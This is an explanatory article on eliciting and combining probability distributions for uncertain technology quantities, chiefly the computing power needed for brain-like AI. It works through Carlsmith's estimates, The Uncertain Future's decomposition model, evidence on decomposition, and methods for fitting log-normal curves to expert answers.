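# Eliciting and Combining Probability Distributions over Technology Quantities, such as the Computing Power Needed for Brain-Like AI

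## How much computing power a brain-like AI needs, and what a full answer looks like

Many technology forecasts depend on a quantity that nobody can yet measure and for which well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands. A standard example is the computing power needed to run a software model of the human brain. A single figure does not show how uncertain the forecaster is, so a fuller answer is a probability distribution, which states how likely each range of values is. Elicitation means using a set procedure to get a person to state their uncertainty as probabilities, and combination, or pooling, means merging several people's distributions into one.

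"Neuromorphic AI" here means human-level AI that programmers make by copying the brain's workings in software, in enough detail to reproduce general intelligence. The programmers would not need to understand why it works. This definition comes from The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a 2009 web application that let visitors build their own AI forecasts. Engineers mostly use "neuromorphic" for computer chips that imitate nerve cells.

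Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a format like scientific notation. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so every FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation of cells and signals into arithmetic operations.

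### Why the estimates lie so far apart

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used models of the auditory cortex and the cerebellum to estimate a range of 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second (10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros). Scaling up a detailed simulation of a small piece of cortex gives about 2×10^19. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 and warns that some do not look credible.

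Most of the spread comes from the choice of how much biological detail to copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, estimates the computing power needed at several levels of detail, and AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. A network of simple units that fire or stay silent needs 10^18 FLOP/s. A model of each cell's electrical behaviour needs 10^22 FLOP/s, and one that also follows the cell's chemistry needs 10^25 FLOP/s. The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, and better arithmetic will not close that gap because each estimate is for a different kind of simulation.

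The Uncertain Future asked its users to assume whatever level of detail they found most plausible. A user's distribution therefore has to reflect uncertainty about both the level and the computing power needed at each level.

### Carlsmith's report

The fullest single answer comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. That amount may be more than the minimum needed. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river, which shows that this many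 bricks are enough but not how few a better design would need.

Carlsmith tried four methods and leans most on the mechanistic one, which counts the signals between cells and estimates the arithmetic needed to model each. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach a synapse every second. One FLOP per arriving spike is enough for a simple model of its effect on the receiving cell, and 100 leaves room for learning and other complications. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The model must also compute when each neuron fires, which takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron in standard neuron models, or the same range for all 10^11 neurons. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since Carlsmith concedes that the low and high settings are "neither principled nor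 fully independent".

The method can underestimate or overestimate the computing power needed. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, the estimate starts at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One group needed an artificial network so large to reproduce a single cortical neuron that reproducing the whole brain the same way would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith shows how the method can overestimate by applying the same style of counting to a V100 graphics chip, which has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock rate of 10^9 ticks per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would get 2×10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 it performs.

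The functional method starts with the computing power a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina leads to 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Using neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire gives 10^16 to 10^20. Comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3×10^17, based on inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

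The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. That would be a firm upper limit if the brain computed by erasing bits as ordinary computers do, but nobody has shown that it does. Carlsmith still thinks a higher requirement is very unlikely, mainly because the brain's machinery uses far more than the minimum energy on each step.

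The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Comparing the brain with a single V100 gives an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s or less, while comparing it with supercomputers gives 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet these numbers and gives them little weight.

Carlsmith judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is under 10%. An appendix gives a fuller distribution for a narrower quantity, the minimum computing power needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. This is close to neuromorphic AI as defined above. Carlsmith puts about 15% below 10^13, 30% between 10^13 and 10^15, 30% between 10^15 and 10^17, 20% between 10^17 and 10^21, and 5% above that, with a best-guess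 median of around 10^15. Carlsmith was still changing these percentages in the last stages of the project, and also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk leaned towards low estimates.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain" and repeat the full span of the 2008 roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30. They estimate the hardware needed for two levels of detail, very simple spiking neurons and neurons of five electrical compartments each. At human scale, both would need a large cluster of graphics chips, within reach of the biggest AI clusters of 2025. Neither model is an upper bound, and neither could form new memories, because both leave out long-term changes at synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that memory and the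 links between chips now limit simulations more than raw FLOP/s does. According to the report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is a shortage of experimental data, not hardware.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates new estimates using two procedures that it treats as equivalent. One gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, and the other gives 6.2×10^18. Both rely on the paper's own model of how the brain computes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^15 to 10^17 from earlier literature and notes that counting the processing in a neuron's branches, and then its slower chemistry, would add orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses Carlsmith's 10^15. None of these papers assigns probabilities to its figures, so Carlsmith's appendix is still the most complete answer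 of its kind, although the forecasting site Metaculus has asked the public a similar question.

### What a probability means here

Carlsmith puts a 45% probability on the computing requirement being below 10^15 FLOP/s, and describes such figures as "credences", or levels of confidence. They cannot be frequencies, because nobody has built many brain models and counted how many ran on that much computing power. The Uncertain Future offers a more practical reading of probabilities as betting odds, which reflect how much a person would risk losing if wrong for a given gain if right. For example, a forecaster who holds 45% would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the requirement is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

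The prices have to be consistent with each other. Someone who pays 60 cents for that ticket and 60 cents for the opposite one spends $1.20 and collects exactly one dollar, a sure loss of 20 cents. Gamblers call this a Dutch book. Dutch book theorems show that an opponent can construct such a loss against anyone whose betting rates break the rules of probability.

People can judge one event likelier than another even without statistics. Many people object that the numbers are invented, because nobody has emulated a human brain, so there are no data and one percentage seems as good as another. The application replies with the example of a pedestrian who looks for cars before crossing a road but does not look up for falling anvils. The pedestrian has no statistics on anvils but still treats cars as the likelier danger. Similarly, a colony on Mars is likelier than a colony on Neptune, and a person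 who can see that must have information from somewhere.

The reply counters the claim that we know nothing, but it gives less support to the particular numbers. We can rank Mars above Neptune without knowing whether Mars deserves 5% or 30%, and a set of betting rates can be consistent but badly wrong. People still assign probabilities because it is hard to do without them. A funder who pays for a large computer to run brain models, or declines to, has acted on some view of the odds, and The Uncertain Future argues that it is sometimes better to make such a view explicit.

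According to the same page, giving one in a million to something that deserves 5% is a far worse mistake than giving 5% to something that better information would put at one in a million. A forecaster who gives 5% already expects better information to shrink it to almost nothing nineteen times out of twenty, so little has gone wrong when that happens.

### Curves, quantiles and two forecasters

A distribution can be drawn as either of two curves. The density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each value, and the area under any stretch of it is the probability that the quantity falls in that stretch. Carlsmith gives 30% to the two orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^15, or 15% each, and 20% to the four between 10^17 and 10^21, or 5% each, so the density is three times as high over the lower stretch. The cumulative curve shows the probability that the quantity is at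 or below a given value. Carlsmith's passes through 15% at 10^13, 45% at 10^15, 75% at 10^17 and 95% at 10^21.

Reading the cumulative curve from probability to value gives the quantiles, also called percentiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so Carlsmith's 75% quantile is 10^17. The median is the 50% quantile, and the central 80% range runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile.

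All of this assumes a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On a linear axis ending at 10^21, everything below 10^19 would fall in the first hundredth of the line.

The distribution that forecasters most often use on this scale is the log-normal. A quantity X is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, or normal distribution. Two numbers then fix everything: the mean m of log10 X, which is also the logarithm of the median, and the standard deviation s (SD), which measures the spread in orders of magnitude. Writing y for log10 X, the density is

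f(y) = exp(−(y − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)).

The Uncertain Future gives the usual argument for this shape, which is that adding many independent random terms produces a bell curve, so multiplying many independent factors produces a log-normal. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate is a product, but of only three factors: synapses, firing rate and FLOPs per spike. Uncertainty about the right level of detail is also a matter of choosing among a few rival models of the brain, which could give a curve with several peaks. Carlsmith's own percentages do not fit a log-normal. With the median at 10^15, the 15% point implies an SD of about 1.9 and the 95% point an SD of about 3.6, so the distribution is much wider above the median than below it. The application's designers chose the simple shape largely to keep their model manageable.

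The application also included two ready-made log-normals for this question, one named after Kurzweil and one after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Neither man had stated a distribution, and the application labelled both curves as its own "interpretation". The two curves are useful as a pair because they differ sharply. From here on, we call them forecaster A and forecaster B.

Forecaster A's curve has an SD of 1 and a mean of 14.5, the midpoint of the exponents in Kurzweil's range of 10^14 to 10^15. It is doubtful that the curve represents Kurzweil's views. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that the same 2005 book also gives 10^16 calculations per second for matching what the brain's regions do and about 10^19 for emulating all their components. Forecaster A gives roughly a 7% chance to anything above 10^16 and about three in a million to anything above 10^19.

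Forecaster B has a mean of 19.3 and an SD of 3. The mean is the base-10 logarithm of 2×10^19, a figure for the computing power needed to simulate the whole brain at the level of detail of the Blue Brain project, which set out to model a column of 10,000 neurons. The application cites Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for this figure, but Blue Brain began in 2005, so the passage must come from one of Bostrom's later postscripts. The original text gave a range of 10^14 to 10^17.

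The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 SDs either side of the mean, so with mean m and SD s, the central 80% range runs from 10^(m − 1.28s) to 10^(m + 1.28s). A's median is 10^14.5 and its range is about 10^13.2 to 10^15.8, a factor of about 370. B's median is 10^19.3 and its range is about 10^15.5 to 10^23.1, a factor of nearly 50 million.

| Chance that the requirement is at or below | A | B | Carlsmith |
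|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 69% | 8% | 45% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 99% | 22% | 75% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | over 99.99% | 71% | 95% |

The tails, or far ends, of a distribution are heavy if they fall off more slowly than an exponential curve, leaving extreme values enough probability to dominate averages. A log-normal has a heavy upper tail when we measure in plain operations per second. The logarithm of its average is m + 1.15s², which puts A's average at fourteen times its median and B's more than ten orders of magnitude above its median. On the logarithmic scale, the same distribution is normal and has thin tails. B gives about a 5% chance that the requirement lies below A's median, while A gives less than a one-in-a-million chance that it lies above B's. A's near-certainty is a dangerous error if B is anywhere near right. Carlsmith, who gave 5% probability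 to values above 10^21, wrote that "long tails seem appropriate in contexts with this level of uncertainty".

Two more terms describe how good a distribution is. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. A forecaster who always answered "between 1 and 10^40" would almost never be wrong but would be useless, so the aim is to be as sharp as calibration allows. A is much sharper than B. We can't tell from one question whether that sharpness is justified, and this question may never have a clean answer, since a working brain model that ran on 10^17 FLOP/s would prove only that 10^17 is enough.

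## Building the answer from separate parts: The Uncertain Future

A forecaster with no intuition for a large unknown quantity may still know a good deal about the things that determine it. Decomposition uses that knowledge by having the forecaster break the question into parts, state an estimate or a full distribution for each part, and combine them arithmetically. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they had no idea what its yearly circulation would be, but they know more than they think, because most would place it between 1,000 and 100 million.

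The idea has a long history in decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, find it in Howard Raiffa's 1968 book on the subject. They add that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider it a key to the success of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. To make a single overall guess, an expert has to do complicated modelling in their head, where mental shortcuts introduce bias. Smaller questions are easier to think about, and a computer can combine the answers.

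### Experiments on decomposition

MacGregor and Armstrong tested when decomposition works. They asked 280 people to estimate quantities with known answers, such as the yearly number of car accidents in the United States. One group estimated each quantity directly, and the other estimated several numbers that multiply together to give the answer. For six of the ten quantities, the answer had at least seven digits and direct guesses varied widely. Decomposition did better on five of these six. Direct guesses about car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant, but the pattern also appears in an earlier experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed. There the typical error on six large, unfamiliar quantities was a factor of 99 for direct guesses and 3 for decomposed ones.

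Decomposition did worse than direct estimation on three of the four smaller quantities. It raised the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47 for the number of Argentines immigrating to the United States each year, which was about 2,800. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole and that the errors in the parts were not independent. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review of the method, also warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

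Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly gave themselves, on average, a 39% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but 11% of their answers were that close. People who broke the question into parts gave themselves a 33% chance on average, and 9% of their answers were that close.

Decomposition seems likely to help in estimating the computing power needed for a brain model, because the number has fifteen or twenty digits and nobody knows it well. But the experiments are an imperfect guide, since their questions came from almanacs and many of the parts were things that ordinary people roughly know, such as the population of the United States. Some parts of a technology forecast are as obscure as the whole. Evidence from real forecasting is also thin. According to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review posted to a discussion forum,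 only a few studies have compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. One such study had people extend a time series by estimating its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. This improved accuracy, but the task is very different from predicting a new technology.

### An alternative to single storylines

The Uncertain Future forecasts when human-level AI will arrive by breaking the question into parts, one of which is the computing power needed for neuromorphic AI. The project began in early 2008 with money from the Singularity Institute, according to the announcement *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). The institute, a nonprofit, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven people did most of the development that summer, according to the notes published with the code (Singularity Institute, *Uncertain Future*).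 *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented the application at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain.

Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each concentrate on one scenario. They cited Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example because it gives ranges for its predictions but no probabilities. Psychological research suggests that even experts become too confident in a specific scenario that is easy to picture. A detailed scenario also depends on many things happening as described. If it has five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. Rayhawk and colleagues report that many users found that their own "mainline" scenario held less than half of their total probability. The rest belonged to a broad "everything else" category, which policymakers tend to neglect.

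The application therefore asked for a distribution even from users who were sure of their best guess. Users set each distribution by dragging a curve. On the screen for computing power, the instructions told them to assume that neuromorphic AI was possible, because an earlier question had covered whether it was. Otherwise, a sceptic might have counted the same doubt twice.

Users could read short claims from published sources beside each curve, and most claims had a button that loaded a matching distribution. Forecasters A and B come from two of those buttons. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted users who knew little about a topic, such as nuclear war, to be able to borrow an expert's view of it and still enter their own estimates on more familiar questions. Two users who disagreed about AI could also compare their inputs to find which one caused the disagreement.

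One drawback of borrowing views is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The Uncertain Future warns users who start from its defaults that they will probably adjust too little. Some of the curves also matched their claims poorly. One claim was that the brain is so complicated that programmers will never get the software right, but the button beside it loaded a curve with a median of 2266 and about a 90% chance that the knowledge arrives between 2183 and 2378.

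### From five answers to one probability

The first result that users saw was the probability that neuromorphic AI exists by a given year. The model behind it assumes that someone will build neuromorphic AI once three conditions hold: AI is possible in principle (P1), the best-funded project can afford enough hardware (P2), and neuroscience has advanced far enough (P3). *A5 Math*, the application's page of mathematical detail, gives the calculation for each year:

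Prob(neuromorphic AI exists) = P1 × P2 × P3.

P1 is a single probability that the user enters for all years, since AI either is or is not possible in principle. P3 rises with time. The user sets a log-normal curve for the number of years after 1950 at which knowledge of the brain becomes sufficient, and P3 for a given year is the share of the area under the curve before that year. The curve labelled "Kurzweil" has its median at 2029, so P3 is about 55% in 2030.

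P2 takes the most work because it depends on three uncertain quantities. V1 is the computing power that a dollar buys, V2 is the budget of the best-funded project in dollars, and V3 is the computing power that neuromorphic AI needs. Hardware is sufficient when the project can buy at least what it needs:

P2 = Prob(V1 × V2 > V3) = Prob(V1 > V3/V2).

The ratio V3/V2 is a threshold, the amount of computing power that each dollar must buy before the project can afford a brain model. The user gives log-normal distributions for V2 and V3, so their logarithms follow bell curves. Dividing two numbers means subtracting their logarithms, and the difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve. If log10 V3 has mean m₃ and SD s₃, and log10 V2 has mean m₂ and SD s₂, then log10(V3/V2) has

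mean = m₃ − m₂ and SD = √(s₃² + s₂²).

The means subtract, but the variances (the squares of the SDs) add. A smaller budget than expected raises the threshold and a larger one lowers it, so uncertainty about the budget always makes the threshold more uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that a dollar buys exactly 10^10 operations per second, and the budget has a median of $10^9 with an SD of 0.5 on the log10 scale. With forecaster B's distribution for V3, the threshold has a log10 mean of 19.3 − 9 = 10.3 and an SD of √(9 + 0.25), or about 3.04. The actual log10 figure, 10, is about a tenth of an SD below that mean, so P2 is about 46%. With forecaster A's distribution, the mean is 14.5 − 9 = 5.5 and the SD is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. The actual figure is then four SDs above the mean, so P2 is almost 100%.

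The same calculation for other prices of computing power gives the following values of P2.

| Operations per second per dollar | P2 with A | P2 with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 67% | 8% |
| 10^8 | 99% | 22% |
| 10^10 | over 99.99% | 46% |
| 10^12 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 10^14 | over 99.99% | 89% |

If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the historical pace quoted in the application, moving down one row takes about ten years. A gives hardware a two-in-three chance of being sufficient in the first row, and B reaches about the same probability three rows later, so their disagreement about the brain corresponds to roughly thirty years of hardware progress.

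The example also shows which input deserves more research, which a single overall guess at a date would not reveal. In B's case, the budget contributes 0.25 of the total variance of 9.25. A forecaster who learned that the budget was exactly a billion dollars would still put P2 at about 46%, while switching from B's view of the brain to A's would settle the hardware question.

In the actual model, V1 is also uncertain. Users estimate when Moore's law, here meaning exponential growth in computing power per dollar, will end. Pat Gelsinger of Intel, one of the experts whose views users could load, expected it to continue through 2029, while Gordon Moore expected a fundamental limit within 10 to 20 years of 2005. The model slows the growth gradually towards a ceiling. Because growth before the end year is exponential, a normal distribution for that year becomes a log-normal distribution for the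 height of the ceiling.

The budget and the requirement, by contrast, stay fixed from the model's start in 2010 to its end in 2070. This is a strong simplification, since a project's funding could grow enormously over sixty years and better programming could reduce the computing power needed. The 2020 biological anchors forecast similarly compares affordable and required computing power but lets both change over time.

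If the forecaster also gives 90% to P1 and 50% to P3, the probability of neuromorphic AI under B's distribution is 0.9 × 0.46 × 0.5, or about 21%.

The application then adds AI that programmers design without copying the brain. Users draw a single curve for its arrival, without breaking the estimate into parts. *A6 Math* combines the two routes by adding their probabilities and subtracting the chance that both succeed. The opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists later questions about how a catastrophe might interrupt research and how boosting human intelligence might speed it up.

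### Why the curves are log-normal

Log-normal curves make the division above easy, and The Uncertain Future argues that they also suit the subject. Its main argument is the one about multiplying independent factors, which applies if uncertainty about a technology comes from several such factors.

A second argument starts from the observation that many real collections of numbers are spread fairly evenly over orders of magnitude, with about as many values between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. A forecaster who expects the same of technology quantities can start with an even spread on the log scale, then concentrate it using rough evidence about the right order of magnitude. A log-normal describes the result, with a single hump around the most likely order of magnitude and probability that falls towards the edges, though not too quickly.

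Neither argument applies very well to dates. A log-normal distribution needs a zero point below which nothing is possible, and the developers set it at 1950, around the time when serious work on AI began. A different starting year would give a different curve. Also, the year in which neuroscience has learned enough is not obviously the result of multiplying other quantities together.

The multiplicative argument is more convincing for computing power, as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate illustrates. Its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, four orders of magnitude wide, comes from multiplying all the low figures for synapses, firing rate and FLOPs per spike, and then all the high ones. If each factor is instead an independent log-normal whose stated range is its central 80%, the widths of the three ranges (1, 1 and 2 orders of magnitude) combine as standard deviations do, to √(1 + 1 + 4), or about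 2.4. The central 80% range of the product is then about 10^13.8 to 10^16.2 FLOP/s.

The narrower range is correct if the errors are independent, because an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. If one mistaken belief about the brain shifts all three estimates in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and the range is the full four orders of magnitude. Assuming independence therefore narrows the range by more than a third on the log scale, without any new evidence about the brain.

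### The independence problem

The developers knew that the independence assumption was false. The Uncertain Future tells users that one piece of information could change several of their answers at once. Its main example is the level of detail that a brain model needs. If programmers have to copy individual neurons, they will need more hardware and more knowledge of the brain than if a coarse model is enough. Hardware and knowledge are therefore likely to be either both sufficient or both insufficient.

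The size of the error depends on how closely the two conditions are linked. Suppose P2 is 46%, as in the example with B, and P3 is 50%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.46 × 0.50 = 23%. If they are fully dependent, so that hardware is never sufficient unless knowledge is too, the chance is 46%. That is the maximum, because the two conditions cannot hold together more often than the less likely one holds. Assuming independence could therefore understate the chance by up to a factor of two in this example.

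A middle case, again with invented numbers, shows how such a link arises. A forecaster sees a 50% chance that a coarse model will be enough and a 50% chance that a fine one will be necessary. If a coarse model is enough, hardware and knowledge each have a 90% chance of being sufficient. If a fine one is necessary, the chances are 2% for hardware and 10% for knowledge. Averaging the two cases gives 46% for hardware and 50% for knowledge, as before. The chance that both are sufficient is 81% in the coarse case and 0.2% in the fine case, which average to about 41%. The chance that neither is sufficient also rises, from 27% under independence to about 45%.

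Both changes are consistent with The Uncertain Future's guidance to users about correlated answers. A person may be too optimistic about every technology, or progress in general may be faster or slower than expected. Either possibility would make both very early dates and long stagnation more likely than in the model's output.

Dependence has the opposite effect when a forecast needs only one of several routes to succeed. Suppose neuromorphic AI has a 23% chance of existing by some year and other human-level AI has a 40% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 23% + 40% − 9%, or about 54%. If neuromorphic AI succeeds only in futures where the other kind does too, the chance is just 40%. When two events are positively correlated, assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that both happen and overestimates the chance that at least one does. The full application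 contains both kinds of step, so it is hard to predict whether its final estimate will be too high or too low.

One way to address the problem in the coarse-and-fine example is to ask about the shared cause first, then ask for the other probabilities in each case. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a standard form of decomposition. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students used it on 32 general knowledge questions. Their answers were more accurate than direct answers and more consistent when repeated. This method requires more questions, since two levels of detail double the number of hardware and knowledge estimates.

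Rayhawk and colleagues hoped to make such links easier to add. Their model is a simple Bayes net, which represents quantities as points in a diagram and the influences between them as arrows. Level of detail could be another point, with arrows to both hardware and knowledge. They described the application as an "early trial project" and wanted later versions to include more variables and to fit parts of the model to historical data.

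### When an overall guess may be better

The Uncertain Future recommends making a direct guess as well as an estimate from the separate parts, because a wide gap between the two shows that at least one is wrong. If the direct guess came from combining the same parts badly in one's head, the model's estimate should be better. But if the guess draws on information that none of the parts captures, it is "not so obvious which estimate is better". For example, a forecaster may have noticed that ambitious scientific projects usually run late. This could reasonably affect a direct guess at the date, but none of the questions about chips, budgets or neurons covers it.

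Such conflicts are common. In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people for the probability that a well-known person would take some action within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. The participants also estimated the action's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would go ahead. Someone who thinks the chance of success is above that minimum should consider the action more likely than not. About 30% of the direct answers contradicted the participant's other two estimates, and nearly two-thirds of participants contradicted themselves at least once. When Gomez and colleagues repeated the original question, most contradictions remained.

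MacGregor and Armstrong report from an earlier experiment that people who do try to reconcile two estimates often settle between them. They advise forecasters to compare how much people disagree, and to use the direct estimate if estimates of the whole vary less than estimates of the parts or of the recombined answer. For neuromorphic AI, estimates of the computing requirement vary far more than estimates of a chip's price or a project's budget, but the application does not break the requirement down any further, so users still have to draw its curve directly.

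## Asking forecasters directly for the whole distribution

After decomposing a quantity, somebody still has to judge a distribution for each of the final parts. In the direct approach, an interviewer asks forecasters for a distribution over the target quantity itself. This avoids the independence problem, and forecasters' answers are easy to compare because they all describe the same quantity. But forecasters have to weigh all the considerations themselves, so their answers depend a lot on how the interviewer asks.

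Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) report in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that direct questions about probabilities are the most common form of elicitation. They also relay the argument that interviewers should ask about things an expert could observe rather than the parameters of a statistical model, because experts know their subject better than they know statistics. Under this approach, an interviewer would ask whether a computer running at 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough for a brain model, rather than ask for the standard deviation of a logarithm.

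### Five formats

In the quickest format, the analyst fixes the shape of the curve in advance and asks the expert for two numbers, usually a mean and a standard deviation (SD). *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software for clinical trials that works this way. An expert who expects 35% of patients to respond to a drug, with an SD of 10 percentage points, gets a curve whose 95% range runs from 17% to 56%. Two numbers are easy to record and calculate with, but few people have an intuition for SDs. The mean is also hard to judge when a distribution is skewed. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people looked at skewed samples and placed the mean too close to the median, though they judged the median fairly well.

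An interviewer can avoid suggesting any figures by asking forecasters for values at fixed percentiles. The interviewer starts with the median, the figure that the computing requirement is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The interviewer then asks what figure would split the lower half into two equally likely parts, which gives the 25% quantile, and asks the same about the upper half to get the 75% quantile. For these three values, forecasters only have to judge when two chances are equal. Percentiles such as the 5% and the 95% are harder, because they require a sense of what one chance in twenty feels like.

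The interviewer can also name values and ask for their probabilities, such as how likely it is that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, or 10^17. Each answer is one point on the cumulative curve. Falconer and colleagues describe a way to check the answers using bets and a two-coloured wheel. The forecaster chooses between a prize if the wheel stops on grey and the same prize if 10^15 turns out to be enough. The interviewer adjusts the size of the grey area until the forecaster has no preference, and the grey share is then the forecaster's probability. Drawing a whole curve this way takes many bets and tires people out, so the method works better as a spot check.

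In the roulette method, the interviewer draws a row of bins covering the possible values and gives the forecaster a fixed number of chips, often 20. The forecaster puts more chips in the more likely bins, and the stacks roughly show the density curve. The forecaster doesn't have to state any probabilities, and can see the shape and adjust it by moving chips. But with 20 chips, each is worth 5%, so a forecaster who thinks a bin has a 1% probability must give it either 0% or 5%.

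On Metaculus, forecasters drag sliders to set the centre and width of a smooth curve, and can add more curves to make a distribution with more than one hump. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (Kantor, 2019) proposes combining a slider with stated values. The expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, then uses the slider to set how much probability lies towards the more distant extreme. Kantor asks for the median because the "most likely" value can mislead. For example, if an expert names 40 as the most likely value, a triangular curve that starts at 20, peaks at 40 and ends at 80 puts two-thirds of the probability above 40, which the expert may not have meant.

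The argument for sliders is that they show forecasters the whole curve, including parts that no question would have covered. But Kantor points out that an expert may accept a curve on a screen just to get to the next step, and that every other format has the same problem.

The table shows how forecaster B, whose log-normal has a mean of 19.3 and an SD of 3, would express the same belief in each format.

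| Format | Forecaster B's answer |
|---|---|
| Fixed shape | mean 19.3, SD 3 |
| Values at fixed percentiles | 25%: 10^17.3; 50%: 10^19.3; 75%: 10^21.3 |
| Probabilities at fixed values | 8% at or below 10^15, 22% at or below 10^17, 71% at or below 10^21 |
| 20 chips, bins three orders of magnitude wide | none below 10^13, then 2, 7, 7 and 3, and 1 above 10^25 |
| Sliders | centre at 10^19.3, widened until the middle half covers four orders of magnitude |

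### Fitting a curve to the answers

Stated percentiles are a handful of points, and an analyst has to draw the curve through them. For a log-normal, two are enough. The quartiles of a bell curve (its 25% and 75% quantiles) lie 0.6745 SDs either side of the mean, so the distance between them, the interquartile range, is 1.349 SDs. Writing q25 and q75 for the base-10 logarithms of the quartiles,

mean = (q25 + q75) / 2 and SD = (q75 − q25) / 1.349.

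Suppose a forecaster puts the quartiles of the computing requirement at 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s. If the base-10 logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed, its mean is 15.5 and its SD is 3/1.349, or about 2.22. The central 90% range extends 1.645 SDs either side of the mean, from about 10^11.8 to 10^19.2 FLOP/s. The interviewer can read this range back and ask whether the forecaster really sees a 5% chance that 10^19.2 FLOP/s would not be enough.

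The fit has to use logarithms. Fitting a bell curve to the same quartiles in plain FLOP/s gives a mean of about 5×10^16 and an SD of about 7×10^16, which puts a quarter of the probability on negative computing power.

A third percentile shows whether the log-normal was a reasonable choice. If the forecaster gives a median of 10^15.5, the curve fits all three answers. If the median is 10^15, the lower quartile is one order of magnitude below it and the upper quartile is two above, so the distribution is skewed towards high values. The lower half implies an SD of about 1.5 and the upper half an SD of about 3.0. The least-squares log-normal fit has its quartiles at 10^13.8 and 10^16.8 and its median at 10^15.3, so it misses all three answers.

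One remedy is to join two half-curves at the median, each with its own SD. The chance that the requirement exceeds 10^21 is then 2.2%, compared with 0.7% for the log-normal fitted to the quartiles alone. Moving the median by half an order of magnitude has tripled the probability of a value more than four orders of magnitude above the upper quartile. Other curves would also fit the data, and they can differ even more in the far tails.

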